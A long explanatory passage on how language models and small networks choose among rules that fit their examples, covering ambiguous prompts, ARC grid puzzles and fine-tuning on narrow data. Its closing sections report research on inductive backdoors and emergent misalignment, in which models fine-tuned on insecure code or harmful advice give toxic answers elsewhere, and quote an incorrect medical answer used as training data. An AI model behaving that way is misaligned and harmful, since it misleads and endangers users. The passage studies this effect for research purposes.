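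A model might also ignore a rule because it cannot detect the feature the rule uses. Si and colleagues suspect this happened with shared words, a feature that was hard to steer either model towards. Failure to detect the feature cannot explain the result for question words, because text-davinci-002 followed that rule almost perfectly when the labels were "be" and "do". But an instruction describing the question-word rule made the model slightly less likely to follow it.

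Overall, the additions worked best when the model already preferred the intended rule or had no strong preference. They were least reliable when the model preferred another rule, which is when a user most needs them.

### People and models on the same prompts

In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) gave people and models the same ambiguous prompts. Their benchmark, AmbiBench, groups six features into three pairs, and each sentence varies in both features of one pair.

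| Pair of features | Example sentence |
|---|---|
| Human or animal; indoors or outdoors | The duck is in the canyon. |
| Religious or secular leader; "he" or "she" | She is in the museum with the rabbi. |
| Proper or common noun; negated or not | Paul Atreides may not be in the film studio. |

One of the two features determines whether the correct answer is X or Y. In the first experiment, the prompt contained two labelled sentences that differed in both features, such as a hawk in a canyon (X) and a director in a museum (Y). The third sentence was a disambiguating example, such as a hiker in a meadow. An informative instruction was to answer X if the sentence mentioned an outdoor location and Y otherwise. An uninformative instruction replaced the feature with the words "category withheld".

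With the informative instruction, people were perfect on five of the six features. Text-davinci-002 and its successor, text-davinci-003, which are large and had instruction training, came close. The other models did relatively poorly, including davinci, which has 175 billion parameters but no instruction training, and smaller models with instruction training.

Nothing in the prompt favours either feature when the instruction is uninformative, and both people and the better models scored about 50%. But when the intended feature was negation, people got every answer right. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation stands out to people but not to the models. The perfect score reflects a preference rather than skill, since someone who always followed negation would get every answer wrong when the proper noun was the intended feature. The evidence is also thin, because only 84 people took part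 in this experiment and each saw one prompt, so about seven people saw each combination of feature and instruction.

### How fast an ideal learner settles the question

In the second experiment, the instruction was always uninformative, and people and models had to work out from up to twenty examples which of two features determined the answer. They guessed each answer and then saw the correct one. Tamkin and colleagues compared them with an ideal learner that guesses at random until the examples rule out one of the two features and makes no mistakes after that.

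Suppose the first sentence is "The hiker is in the cave" and its label is X. X could mean "human" or "outdoors". A second sentence separates these rules only if exactly one feature changes, as in "The boar is in the prairie". If both features change, or neither does, the two rules predict the same label. The features vary independently and each value is equally likely, so each new example separates the rules half the time. After k examples, both rules still fit with probability (½)ᵏ⁻¹, and in that case the learner has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. For one or more examples, its expected accuracy on the next sentence is

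1 − ½ × (½)ᵏ⁻¹ = 1 − 2⁻ᵏ

This learner is not quite ideal. When both rules fit the examples, they still agree on half of all new sentences, so a better learner would guess only on the other half. Its expected accuracy is 1 − 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾.

| Examples seen | Chance that both rules still fit | Accuracy of the benchmark's ideal learner | Accuracy of the better learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
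| 2 | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 25% | 87.5% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 99.9% | 99.95% |

Every model fell well short of the benchmark's ideal learner. The best model, text-davinci-002, significantly outperformed the 96 human participants. The participants did about as well as curie, a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights, and curie did better than the much larger davinci. Instruction training made curie worse but davinci much better.

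Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling these results superhuman, since their participants may have been tired or distracted. The ideal learner also has an advantage over both people and models, because it knows that only two features could matter. This narrow prior is the main reason it learns so fast. If a learner instead started with a hundred unrelated features, each equally likely to take either value, about six of the 99 wrong features would still fit after five examples, and it would take about ten examples to eliminate nearly all of them. A person who wonders about the length of the sentence, its verb or the order of the answers is in this position.

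The same ambiguity can arise without anyone designing it. Tamkin and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 two examples of commands that create online storage for a customer. Both customers had Japanese names, and both commands specified a data centre in Japan. When the next customer was called Margaret Richards, the model sometimes chose Japan and sometimes another region. It chose another region far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. After a third example, which specified Japan for a customer whose name had the same origin as the new customer's, the model was nearly always right for other names of that origin.

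### Practice with ambiguity

OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to follow instructions, so its skill at working out a rule from examples needs explaining. OpenAI had reported that some of the training prompts combined an instruction with a few examples. Tamkin and colleagues guessed that some of these instructions were ambiguous, which would have given the model practice in using examples to resolve the ambiguity.

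To test this, they fine-tuned davinci on 272 ambiguous prompts covering four of the six features, then evaluated it on the other two. They did this three times, holding out a different pair each time. The fine-tuned model caught up with text-davinci-002 on all three pairs and seemed to do better over the first eight examples.

As a control, they fine-tuned davinci on similar prompts in which only one feature varied. A prompt might contain both people and animals but only indoor locations. These models did not improve. A model can answer the control prompts without working out which of two varying features matters, so it gets no practice at that. The method resembles McCoy and Griffiths's meta-learning.

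The fine-tuning result is good evidence that training on ambiguous examples can improve a model, but weaker evidence that such training explains text-davinci-002's behavior, since OpenAI did not release that model's training data. All six tasks also use short sentences built from templates, with exactly two varying features, so the fine-tuned model may have learned to rely on that format.

### Choosing a known task or learning a new one

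These experiments raised the question of whether a model uses the examples only to identify which familiar task the user has in mind or learns a new mapping from them. The models are long superseded, but researchers still debate the question.

Xie and colleagues proposed the first account in 2021. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, extend it to cover instructions. They treat pretraining as a prior over tasks and the prompt as evidence about which task produced it. For a rival task t and the intended task t*, leaving aside anything the new input itself reveals, the posterior odds are

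P(t | prompt) / P(t* | prompt) = [P(t) / P(t*)] × [P(instruction | t) / P(instruction | t*)] × [P(examples | t) / P(examples | t*)]

If both tasks make the examples equally probable, as in most of Si and colleagues' prompts, the last ratio is 1 and the choice depends on the prior and the instruction. If the examples distinguish the tasks, each new example multiplies the last ratio again, but a single instruction counts only once. Tong and colleagues prove that an ideal predictor of this kind approaches the right answers exponentially fast as the number of examples grows.

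In this account, a clumsy instruction does a fixed amount of harm, which enough examples can outweigh. Tong and colleagues describe a speaker of Indian English who asks a model to "revert" with some numbers, meaning to reply. A model trained on a lot of computer code associates the word with undoing a change. Examples of replies should eventually correct the misunderstanding, as long as the model has learned the task of drafting a reply. But for wordings that were never paired with the task in training, Tong and colleagues' proof needs an extra assumption about how the model treats them, so it does not guarantee what a real model will do.

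Si and colleagues cite a finding by Min and colleagues (2022) that supports the first account. Models could often do well on standard tasks even when the examples in the prompt had random labels. The models cannot have learned how inputs relate to labels from these examples. They probably used the examples to identify what kind of text to expect and which answers were possible, then applied a mapping they had already learned.

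On the Bayesian account, a model can never infer a task that it gives a prior probability of zero. Tong and colleagues suggest that the model could still do such a task if someone broke it down into familiar steps.

Other evidence suggests that models do learn new mappings. Si and colleagues also cite work by Wei and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues (both 2023), in which large models could follow examples whose labels were reversed, such as "negative" for good reviews, or unrelated to the task. Smaller models tended to keep to the labels' usual meanings.

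*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao, 2026) traces how models learn arbitrary labels within a single prompt. Certain parts of the network store each example's class at the position of its label. The model can then look up the label that goes with a new input's class. An early signal allows this lookup only once some label has appeared twice, and until then the model favours no label. Gao found the same parts in models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights.

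This mechanism would let a model attach a new label to a class it can already recognise. This goes beyond choosing a known task but doesn't require learning an unfamiliar way to divide the inputs. The two accounts are therefore compatible, and much of what looks like learning a new task may be learning new labels for familiar classes.

A model can also fail to infer a task from examples even though it can do the task when told the rule. In *An Incomplete Loop*, Liu, Neubig and Andreas (2024) gave GPT-4-turbo five examples of a rule such as "multiply by 20 and subtract 13". Two examples with different inputs determine a linear rule, so five are normally enough for a learner that expects one. The model answered 30% of new questions correctly from the examples and 96% when the researchers told it the rule. Across several tasks and models, Liu and colleagues found little relation between how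 well a model learned from examples and how well it could state the rule behind them. Tamkin and colleagues had similarly found that text-davinci-002 often could not name the feature it was using.

### Functions and grammars that no model has seen

Randomly generated tasks test for new learning more directly, because pretraining cannot have included them. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, gave models up to 49 numerical inputs and outputs of a random function and asked for the output at a new input. They mainly used three open Qwen3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights.

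The researchers drew the functions from *Gaussian processes*, which are priors over functions. A Gaussian process specifies how similar the outputs for two inputs should be, given how far apart the inputs are. Some of these priors favour smooth curves and others jagged ones. Because the researchers knew which prior had generated each function, they could calculate the predictions of a learner that started with that prior.

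The models' errors were generally close to those of the learner with the right prior, and well below those of a method that copies the output of the nearest known input. Coming close to the learner is the more impressive result. Beating the copying method is a weak result because, in the paper's stated settings, the random noise varies as much as the function does, so a model that always answered zero would do as well as the copying method at its best.

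To measure the models' own bias, Akata and colleagues checked which Gaussian process made the models' predictions most probable. Jagged functions fitted best with one input variable, and smooth ones with three or four. People seem to expect smooth functions in every case. The models' apparent preference for jagged functions is uncertain, however, because the researchers found that their measure favours such functions whatever the learner does. It classified even a learner that expected smooth functions as expecting jagged ones. After a correction, smoother functions sometimes fitted the models best, though the models still seemed to expect values to change over short distances.

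Fine-tuning a small fraction of the weights on smooth functions made the models' predictions smoother and reduced their errors on new smooth functions. As with McCoy and Griffiths's networks, training on tasks drawn from a chosen prior gave the models some of that prior.

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) used formal languages as the new tasks and gave models the same example strings either in a prompt or as fine-tuning data. It tested 18 open models with up to 13 billion weights and no instruction training. A model counted as having learned a language if it gave valid strings a higher probability than strings with one symbol added, removed or changed. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

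After fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 examples in a prompt, the average score for a family of models ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. When the researchers changed the grammar after the models had learned it, neither fine-tuning nor prompting had an advantage, and both worked well only on the grammar closest to the original.

Ghosh and colleagues compared the biases of the two methods by checking whether the same strings were hard to predict with both. Agreement was moderate with few examples and tended to fall as the models learned the language better. This is probably because both methods start from the same pretrained weights, and the predictions still largely reflect those weights when there are few examples. With more examples, each method changes the predictions in its own way.

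In-context learning also depended on which symbols the language used, even when the grammar stayed the same. It worked worst with symbols the model had barely seen in pretraining. A learner that used only the pattern of the examples would do equally well with digits, letters or rare symbols. So models can learn new patterns from a prompt, but pretraining affects how well they do it.

### Order and position

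How a user arranges a prompt can also change a model's answers, even though the arrangement gives no information about the task. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) lists several such known biases. Models tend to favour the label that appears most often in the examples, the label that appears last, and words that are common in general. They may also copy words from the examples instead of working out the task. Si and colleagues allowed for some of these effects by shuffling their examples and adjusting for the models' general preference for one label.

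Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, moved the whole block of examples to different places in the prompt. Across ten open models, putting the examples at the start gave the most accurate and stable answers, with gains of up to six percentage points. Placement affected smaller models the most, but it also somewhat affected large ones on complex tasks.

An ideal Bayesian learner would ignore the order of independent examples, because multiplying their probabilities gives the same result in any order. But *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) found that when one example contradicted the others, the harm to a language model's performance depended on that example's position. The models' last layers assigned high confidence to both the right rule and the wrong one, and the models sometimes failed to choose the right one.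 A text classifier built from a prompt may therefore change its answers when someone reorders the examples.

### When examples override what a model knows

Text-davinci-002 kept following sentiment when eight examples contradicted it. Recent models can have the opposite problem, following examples they should disregard. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 3,500 prompts around false theories in subjects such as physics, history and statistics. Each prompt contained several worked examples that consistently followed the false theory, then a question for which the theory and the real rule gave different answers. The wording suggested that the theory did not apply, for instance by presenting it as someone's personal idea, but no prompt included a statement that it was false.

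Li and colleagues counted the real answer as correct. Of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that matched either rule, 55% followed the real one, the highest share among six recent models. The other five ranged from 14% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 45% for Kimi K3.

The examples mattered more than the statement of the theory. In base models from the Qwen3 family, removing the examples raised the share of real answers by about 30 percentage points on average, and removing only the statement raised it by about 8. The share of real answers fell from 28% in the model with 0.6 billion weights to 24% in the model with 14 billion, even though accuracy on an ordinary test of in-context learning rose from 45% to 72%.

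These results show that recent models can follow a rule that contradicts what they learned in pretraining, which is hard to explain if examples only select a mapping the model already knows. It is less clear that the models made a mistake, because someone who gives several worked examples of a theory and then asks a similar question may well want the theory's answer, even if the prompt calls it a personal idea. Both readings fit many of these prompts, and Li and colleagues chose which one to score as correct.

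Li and colleagues then fine-tuned models on pairs of prompts that asked the same question. The rule in the examples applied to one prompt, and the wording of the other indicated that it did not. Averaged over four models, this training raised accuracy by about 6% on the ordinary test and by about 9% on the questions about false theories. Two earlier training methods, which reward a model only for following its examples, had made models more likely to accept the false theories. As with Tamkin and colleagues' 272 prompts, the models improved when their training included cases in which they had to decide which rule the user meant.

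## Grid puzzles solved with and without pretraining

A language model's pretraining data may have included the task it is prompted with, or one much like it. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of visual puzzles, each with a different rule. François Chollet, a machine-learning researcher, designed it to make this kind of preparation difficult.

A puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. An answer is correct only if its size and all its cells are right, and the solver gets two attempts. The original puzzles, from 2019, are now called ARC-AGI-1. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025.

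### One puzzle and two rules

The grids below are invented, but the first of the two rules comes from a real ARC puzzle. R stands for red, B for blue and a dot for black.

| Pair 1, input | Pair 1, output | Pair 2, input | Pair 2, output | Test input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R R R · | R R R · | · · · · | · · · · | R · · · |
| R · R · | R B R · | · R · R | · R B R | R · · · |
| R R R · | R R R · | · R · R | · R B R | R R R · |
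| · · · · | · · · · | · R R R | · R R R | · · · · |

One rule colours blue every black cell in the smallest rectangle that contains the red shape. Another colours a black cell blue if it has red cells on both sides in its row. Each rule gives the right output for both pairs. On the test grid, the rectangle rule turns four cells blue and the row rule changes nothing.

The second pair eliminates some rules, such as "Colour any area that red completely encloses", which fits the first pair but not the second, where the shape is open at the top. But the test grid has 16 cells, so there are 10¹⁶ possible answers of the right size, and the pairs alone rule out none of them. A solver who has thought of both rules can use the two attempts to submit both answers, but needs a prior to narrow the 10¹⁶ possibilities to those two.

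### Chollet's list of priors

Chollet introduced the puzzles in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines intelligence as how efficiently a learner turns its priors and experience into skill at tasks that are new to it. Suppose two solvers with the same priors each get 40% of the puzzles right, but one has practised on a million similar puzzles and the other on none. The second is more intelligent by this definition.

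A fair comparison therefore requires knowing what each solver brought to the test. Chollet's solution was to name the priors that a solver may assume. He took them from psychologists' work on *core knowledge*, which people share from early childhood. As Liao and Gu (2025) summarise the list in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, it has four themes:

- Objects persist, and may interact with each other.
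- Some objects are agents that pursue goals.
- Objects can be counted, compared and sorted, using simple arithmetic.
- Shapes can be rotated, mirrored, moved, combined or repeated.

The puzzles require no language or facts about the world. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on Chollet's paper, points out that they also don't cover all of core knowledge.

The list limits which ideas a rule may use but doesn't rank the permitted rules. Both rules for the invented puzzle are permitted, since the rectangle rule treats the red cells as one object and the row rule uses the positions of cells. Puzzle authors have to rely on solvers to roughly share their own ranking of such rules.

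### How people did

Reported human scores come from quite different tests. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. (ARC Prize is the foundation that runs an annual competition on the puzzles.) In one test, two people tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every puzzle.

Liao and Gu cite a study by LeGris and colleagues (2024) in which the average person solved 76.2% of the public training puzzles and an expert solved 98.5%. Researchers usually test their systems on the public evaluation puzzles, which are harder, so an average person would probably score lower on those.

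For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers recruited members of the public, and between two and ten of them attempted each puzzle. At least two people solved each puzzle selected for the set. This is sometimes reported as a human score of 100%, but it doesn't mean that any one person solved every puzzle. A puzzle that two out of ten people solved counts the same as one that everybody solved, and the organisers' report gives no average score.

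The selection also affects which priors help on the test, because it removes any puzzle for which nobody chooses the rule the puzzle's author had in mind. The remaining answers reflect how at least some people choose among rules that fit the examples. A solver with other preferences could find a rule that fits every example pair and still fail.

### A network trained on one puzzle

Liao and Gu built CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 weights. It starts from random weights for each puzzle and trains only on that puzzle, for about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card. It solved 20% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 34.75% of the 400 training puzzles. Chollet and colleagues report that it scored 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

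The method looks for a short description of the whole puzzle, including the missing answer. The network takes random numbers as input and outputs a probability for each colour in each cell of every grid. Training adjusts the network's weights and the distribution of the random numbers to reduce a total that is, apart from some weighting of its two terms,

L = bits of information in the input + bits needed to correct the known grids

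The first term measures how far the input's distribution has moved from pure noise. The second adds up −log₂ of the probability the network gave the right colour in each known cell. A cell adds 1 bit if that probability was 50%, and about 0.01 bits if it was 99%. The missing grid adds no bits whatever it contains, so the network fills it in according to its description of the other grids. The final guesses are roughly the two answers that come up most often during training.

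The invented puzzle has five known grids with 80 cells in total. Each cell has one of three colours, so listing them one by one takes about 127 bits. A rule that produces the two outputs from their inputs saves up to 51 of those bits. The rectangle rule and the row rule save the same amount, so the choice between them depends on which one the network can express more briefly. CompressARC therefore has a simplicity bias, like the untrained networks in the Boolean experiments, and its design determines which rules count as simple.

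Liao and Gu built several symmetries into that language. The network treats a puzzle the same way if its pairs are reordered, its colours (except black) are swapped, or its grids are rotated or flipped. A puzzle that uses all nine colours besides black has 8 × 9!, or about 2.9 million, versions that differ only in colour and orientation. To treat rows differently from columns, the network has to put extra information into its input, which adds to the total. This counts against the row rule but does not settle the puzzle, because the rule "between two red cells in its row or column" treats both directions alike and also fits both pairs and leaves the test grid unchanged.

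The rest of the bias comes from operations that Liao and Gu designed for grids, such as shifting everything by one cell or carrying a value across the grid in one direction. They think particular layers give the network particular abilities. The network can fill in missing areas, crop, join dots with lines and move shapes short distances, but it cannot count, rotate shapes, tell whether a shape is connected or plan an agent's movements. It therefore lacks several of the priors on Chollet's list.

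In one puzzle, light blue lines divide a grid into boxes, and the solver has to colour each box according to its direction from the centre. After 50 training steps, CompressARC's answer had the lines in the right places but no sensible colours. By step 200, it had patches of colour that stopped at the lines, and by step 350 the boxes on each side had the right colours. At the end, nearly all the information in the input was in a table matching colours to directions and in the positions of the lines. Liao and Gu call this a lucky run, because in some repetitions the network lost part of that information early and then usually failed.

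### What the single-puzzle result depends on

Liao and Gu also trained a U-Net, a standard image network, on the same puzzles, one at a time. It solved three of the 400 evaluation puzzles (0.75%), while CompressARC solved 80. Some of the gap arose because the U-Net automatically failed any puzzle whose output differed in size from its input. Even so, this is the clearest evidence from ARC that the learner's bias matters, because neither network had any training data beyond the puzzle it was solving.

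The comparison with the U-Net cannot show which part of the bias helped, because the U-Net lacked both the special operations and the pressure to compress. Compression is also less thorough than the theory suggests, because the total leaves out the network's own weights, an omission Liao and Gu admit is "somewhat reckless". At 16 bits each, the weights would take up about 1.2 million bits, so in principle the network could store the invented puzzle's 127 bits there without adding to the total.

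With 100 guesses instead of two, CompressARC would have solved 31% of the evaluation puzzles. So for about one puzzle in nine, it produced the right answer but missed the puzzle because at least two other answers came up more often.

The network trained on one puzzle at a time, but Liao and Gu used the 400 training puzzles to improve its design. Chollet's definition takes this into account, since he wants to know how a system copes with tasks that neither its training nor its developers prepared it for. *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021), an earlier attempt based on compression, calls this "developer-aware generalization". Developers' knowledge can help even a simpler method solve many puzzles. A program with no neural network or training data solved 40% of a private set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by trying out hand-written rules by brute force.

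### A network trained on many puzzles

The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million weights, about ninety times as many as CompressARC but very few by current standards. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports that the model solved 44.6% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

The model keeps a current answer and a set of working notes, both stored as numbers. A small two-layer network updates the notes six times using the input grid, the current answer and the previous notes, then uses the notes to revise the answer. Each improvement step repeats this cycle three times, and the model takes up to 16 steps. During training, the model has to match the correct output after every step, so it learns to improve whatever answer it has so far.

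It has no general pretraining on text or pictures, but it learns from many puzzles at once. For ARC-AGI-1, its training data come from the benchmark's 800 public puzzles and 160 from a similar collection. The data include the example pairs of the evaluation puzzles, but not the answers to their test grids. Each puzzle also appears in 1,000 altered copies with different colours, orientations or positions, making almost a million versions. Training took about three days on four data-centre processors.

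The model learns from these altered copies much of what Liao and Gu built into CompressARC's design. For example, if a rule still works when red becomes green, the particular colour probably doesn't matter. To answer, the model solves the test grid and altered copies of it, reverses the alterations in the resulting answers, and takes the most common one.

The network's design also matters, and a bias that suits one kind of puzzle can hurt performance on another. Jolicoeur-Martineau tested two versions of the network. One uses *self-attention*, which lets each cell draw information from other cells depending on what they contain. The other combines cells using fixed weights for each position.

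| Version | Hard Sudokus | Mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Fixed weights for each position | 87.4% | 0.0% | 29.6% | 2.4% |

A Sudoku has the same layout every time, so fixed connections between positions work well. In ARC, a shape can appear anywhere on a grid of almost any size.

### How the examples reach the model

A person solving a puzzle looks at the example pairs and then at the test grid, but the Tiny Recursive Model receives only the test grid and an identification number for the puzzle. It can use the example pairs only because it trained on them earlier with the same number.

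Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested how much the model depends on each puzzle's number. A public copy of the model scored 40% on the evaluation puzzles, but its score fell to zero when they replaced each number with a wrong or blank one. They suggest that the number retrieves a stored procedure for that puzzle, though they did not look inside the network to check. The model cannot attempt a new puzzle without first training on that puzzle's examples.

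The model therefore learns from a few examples only in a limited sense. It learns each puzzle's rule from a few pairs, but the network that represents the rule has trained on hundreds of other puzzles. In this respect the model resembles McCoy and Griffiths's prior-trained network, except that it learns the new puzzle and the others together.

### Which parts of the small models mattered

The Tiny Recursive Model simplifies the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million weights in two modules, one fast and one slow. HRM's creators credited this brain-inspired arrangement for the model's score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (August 2025) reports tests that removed or replaced HRM's components.

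In tests on non-public puzzles, the model solved 32% of those from ARC-AGI-1 and 2% of those from ARC-AGI-2. When an ordinary transformer of the same size replaced the model's two modules, the score stayed within about five points of the original, so the modules contributed little.

Repeatedly revising the answer mattered much more. Adding one round of revision raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. The benefit came mostly from revision during training. Even when limited to a single pass, a model trained with many rounds scored over 15 points higher than one trained without revision. Roye-Azar and colleagues found something similar in the Tiny Recursive Model, whose score rose only from 38.25% after its first step to 40.5% after its fourth.

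Altered copies of each puzzle were also essential, though 300 per puzzle worked almost as well as 1,000, and even 30 came close. In the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, the copies helped more in training than in the final vote. The vote mattered more in the Tiny Recursive Model, where Roye-Azar and colleagues obtained 29.25% from a single unaltered grid and 40% from a vote over 1,000 versions.

To find out how much the model learned from other puzzles, ARC Prize removed all the training data except the example pairs of the 400 evaluation puzzles. The score fell from 41% to 31%. ARC Prize concluded that the model mostly works out each test puzzle from its own examples, much as CompressARC does. But the model that scored 31% could still learn from the 399 other puzzles. ARC Prize guessed that training on each puzzle separately would give about 21%, though nobody had run that test. If the guess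 is right, about half of the original score came from other puzzles.

### Large pretrained models

Liao and Gu report that OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, at more than $200 per puzzle. Large models did much worse on ARC-AGI-2 at first, then improved quickly. In October 2025, Jolicoeur-Martineau reported that her 7-million-weight model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 4.9%. By December 2025, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per puzzle.

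Computation accounts for some of these gains. Chollet and colleagues describe a program by the company Poetiq that has Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers. The program raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, but it also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. The winning entry in the 2025 competition, whose developers trained it heavily on artificial puzzles, scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on the benchmark, finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

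These costs cover only the test. Chollet's definition also counts experience, which for a large model includes pretraining. Counting all of it toward ARC would be unfair, since the same pretraining supports thousands of other tasks, as a person's childhood does. But ignoring it would treat the model as if it had started with only the priors on Chollet's list.

### Do the scores come from familiar puzzles?

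Chollet and colleagues argue that the large models' success depends on how well their training covers the kind of task they face. Their evidence includes a line from Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning, in which the model called 3 green and 6 magenta. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt contained only grids of numbers and did not mention colours or ARC, so the model's training data almost certainly included ARC puzzles.

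Knowing the colours does not reveal a puzzle's rule, so the greater concern is that a model trained on many public ARC puzzles learns what kinds of rules their designers like. If the private puzzles are similar enough, the model can do well on them without seeing their answers. Chollet and colleagues believe this is happening, accidentally or on purpose, but say they cannot measure how much it helps.

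Some practice is legitimate, because the organisers published the training puzzles to teach solvers the necessary priors. Liao and Gu used these puzzles to design their network, and Jolicoeur-Martineau used them as training data. The disagreement is about how much a solver can learn from public puzzles before the private ones stop being new to it.

Chollet and colleagues also say that people's reasoning does not depend on knowledge in the way the models' reasoning does. Video-game experiments by Dubey and colleagues suggest that the difference is smaller, since people did much worse without familiar visual cues, though much of the knowledge that mattered in the games was very general.

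Liao and Gu instead conclude from the benchmark that intelligence need not come from massive pretraining. Their result shows that a carefully designed network can sometimes solve a puzzle after training on that puzzle alone. But on the harder puzzles, CompressARC's score fell from 20% to 4% and the Tiny Recursive Model's fell from 44.6% to 7.8%, and pretrained models have since scored much higher than both. A hand-built bias seems to work only on puzzles that can be solved with the operations its designers thought to include.

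None of these comparisons isolates the effect of pretraining, because the small networks and the large models also differ in size, design, puzzle practice and computation. A cleaner test would compare copies of one network given different amounts of pretraining, as Warstadt and colleagues did with RoBERTa, and would exclude ARC puzzles from the pretraining data.

In 2026, ARC Prize addressed the problem of familiar puzzles by releasing ARC-AGI-3, a test in which the solver explores small interactive environments and has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. Both runs used the same pretrained model, and the higher score came at a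 lower reasoning setting, so the difference was probably due to how much of its earlier work the model could reuse. Memory of particular puzzles cannot easily explain either score, because the environments were not public, but practice on similar games could still have helped.

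## Fine-tuning a large model on a small, narrow dataset

On the grid puzzles, pretrained models often settled on the rule the puzzle's author had in mind. The same kind of rich prior can lead a model to a rule nobody intended. A developer who fine-tunes a language model on a few examples of one skill usually wants it to learn that skill and otherwise stay the same. But if the examples cover only that skill, they contain no information about how the model should behave elsewhere.

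### Old names for birds

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were the nineteenth century. For example, it described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

At least two hypotheses fit the training data: "use old names for birds" and "speak from that period". Both lead to the same answers about bird names but different answers about what year it is, so a single training example asking the year would have distinguished them.

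The first hypothesis probably seems more natural to a person, but the second fits better with the text a language model has learned to predict. Most documents that routinely use these bird names are old and old-fashioned on other subjects too, and few otherwise modern writers use the names. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) generalise this idea in their persona selection model. In the summary given by *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026), a language model learns a distribution over personas, or characters, in pretraining, and later training narrows this to certain versions of the assistant.

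More bird names would not help distinguish a nineteenth-century writer from a modern assistant that uses old names only for birds. Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary modern assistant gives an outdated name in one of every thousand answers and a nineteenth-century writer gives one in half of them. Each outdated name in the training data then multiplies the odds in favour of the writer over the ordinary assistant by 500, so five names outweigh initial odds of a trillion to one against the writer. But the assistant that uses old names only for birds can predict the data as well as the writer can, so the examples never change the odds between those two.

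Other training data can have the same effect. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches for sets of about 150 prompts and answers whose side effects a reader would not expect. Some of these sets made a small model answer as if it were in the nineteenth century, and 85% of those also had a detectable effect of this kind on all five other models they tested. However, some of the sets lost their side effect when Ye and colleagues repeated the training, and they note that Betley and colleagues had seen similar instability.

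### From bad advice to bad behaviour

The best-known example is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of harmful answer makes a model behave badly on many unrelated subjects. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models on code with security vulnerabilities. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models wrote insecure code as intended but also gave toxic answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

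The misalignment did not appear when the training data contained secure code, or when the prompts presented the insecure code as educational. The educational version is the more informative control. A helpful assistant might well write insecure code for a lesson, so those examples are much weaker evidence that the assistant is malicious.

Later studies produced the effect with harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. In one medical example, a user asks whether a new exercise routine and a dietary supplement affect their eligibility to give blood. The incorrect answer is that either one disqualifies them immediately and that they should avoid both for six months.

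*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) notes that experts failed to predict emergent misalignment in a pre-registered survey (one whose plan is fixed before the answers are collected). Their prior about what a model would learn from such data was evidently wrong.

### Forcing the narrow solution

One possible explanation is that the models could not learn to be harmful in one field only. Soligo and colleagues showed that they could. They trained models on harmful medical advice and added a penalty for changing their answers to other questions. In outline, training minimised

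loss on the medical examples + λ × D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' predictions on the other questions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. D is zero if the predictions are identical and grows as they move apart. With this penalty, the models gave harmful medical advice but otherwise behaved normally.

The researchers then compared the narrow solution with the general one that ordinary fine-tuning finds. They measured efficiency by how well each solution fitted the medical examples for a given size of change to the model, and stability by how much worse the fit became when they slightly altered that change. The general solution was more efficient and more stable. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow models drifted back towards general misalignment.

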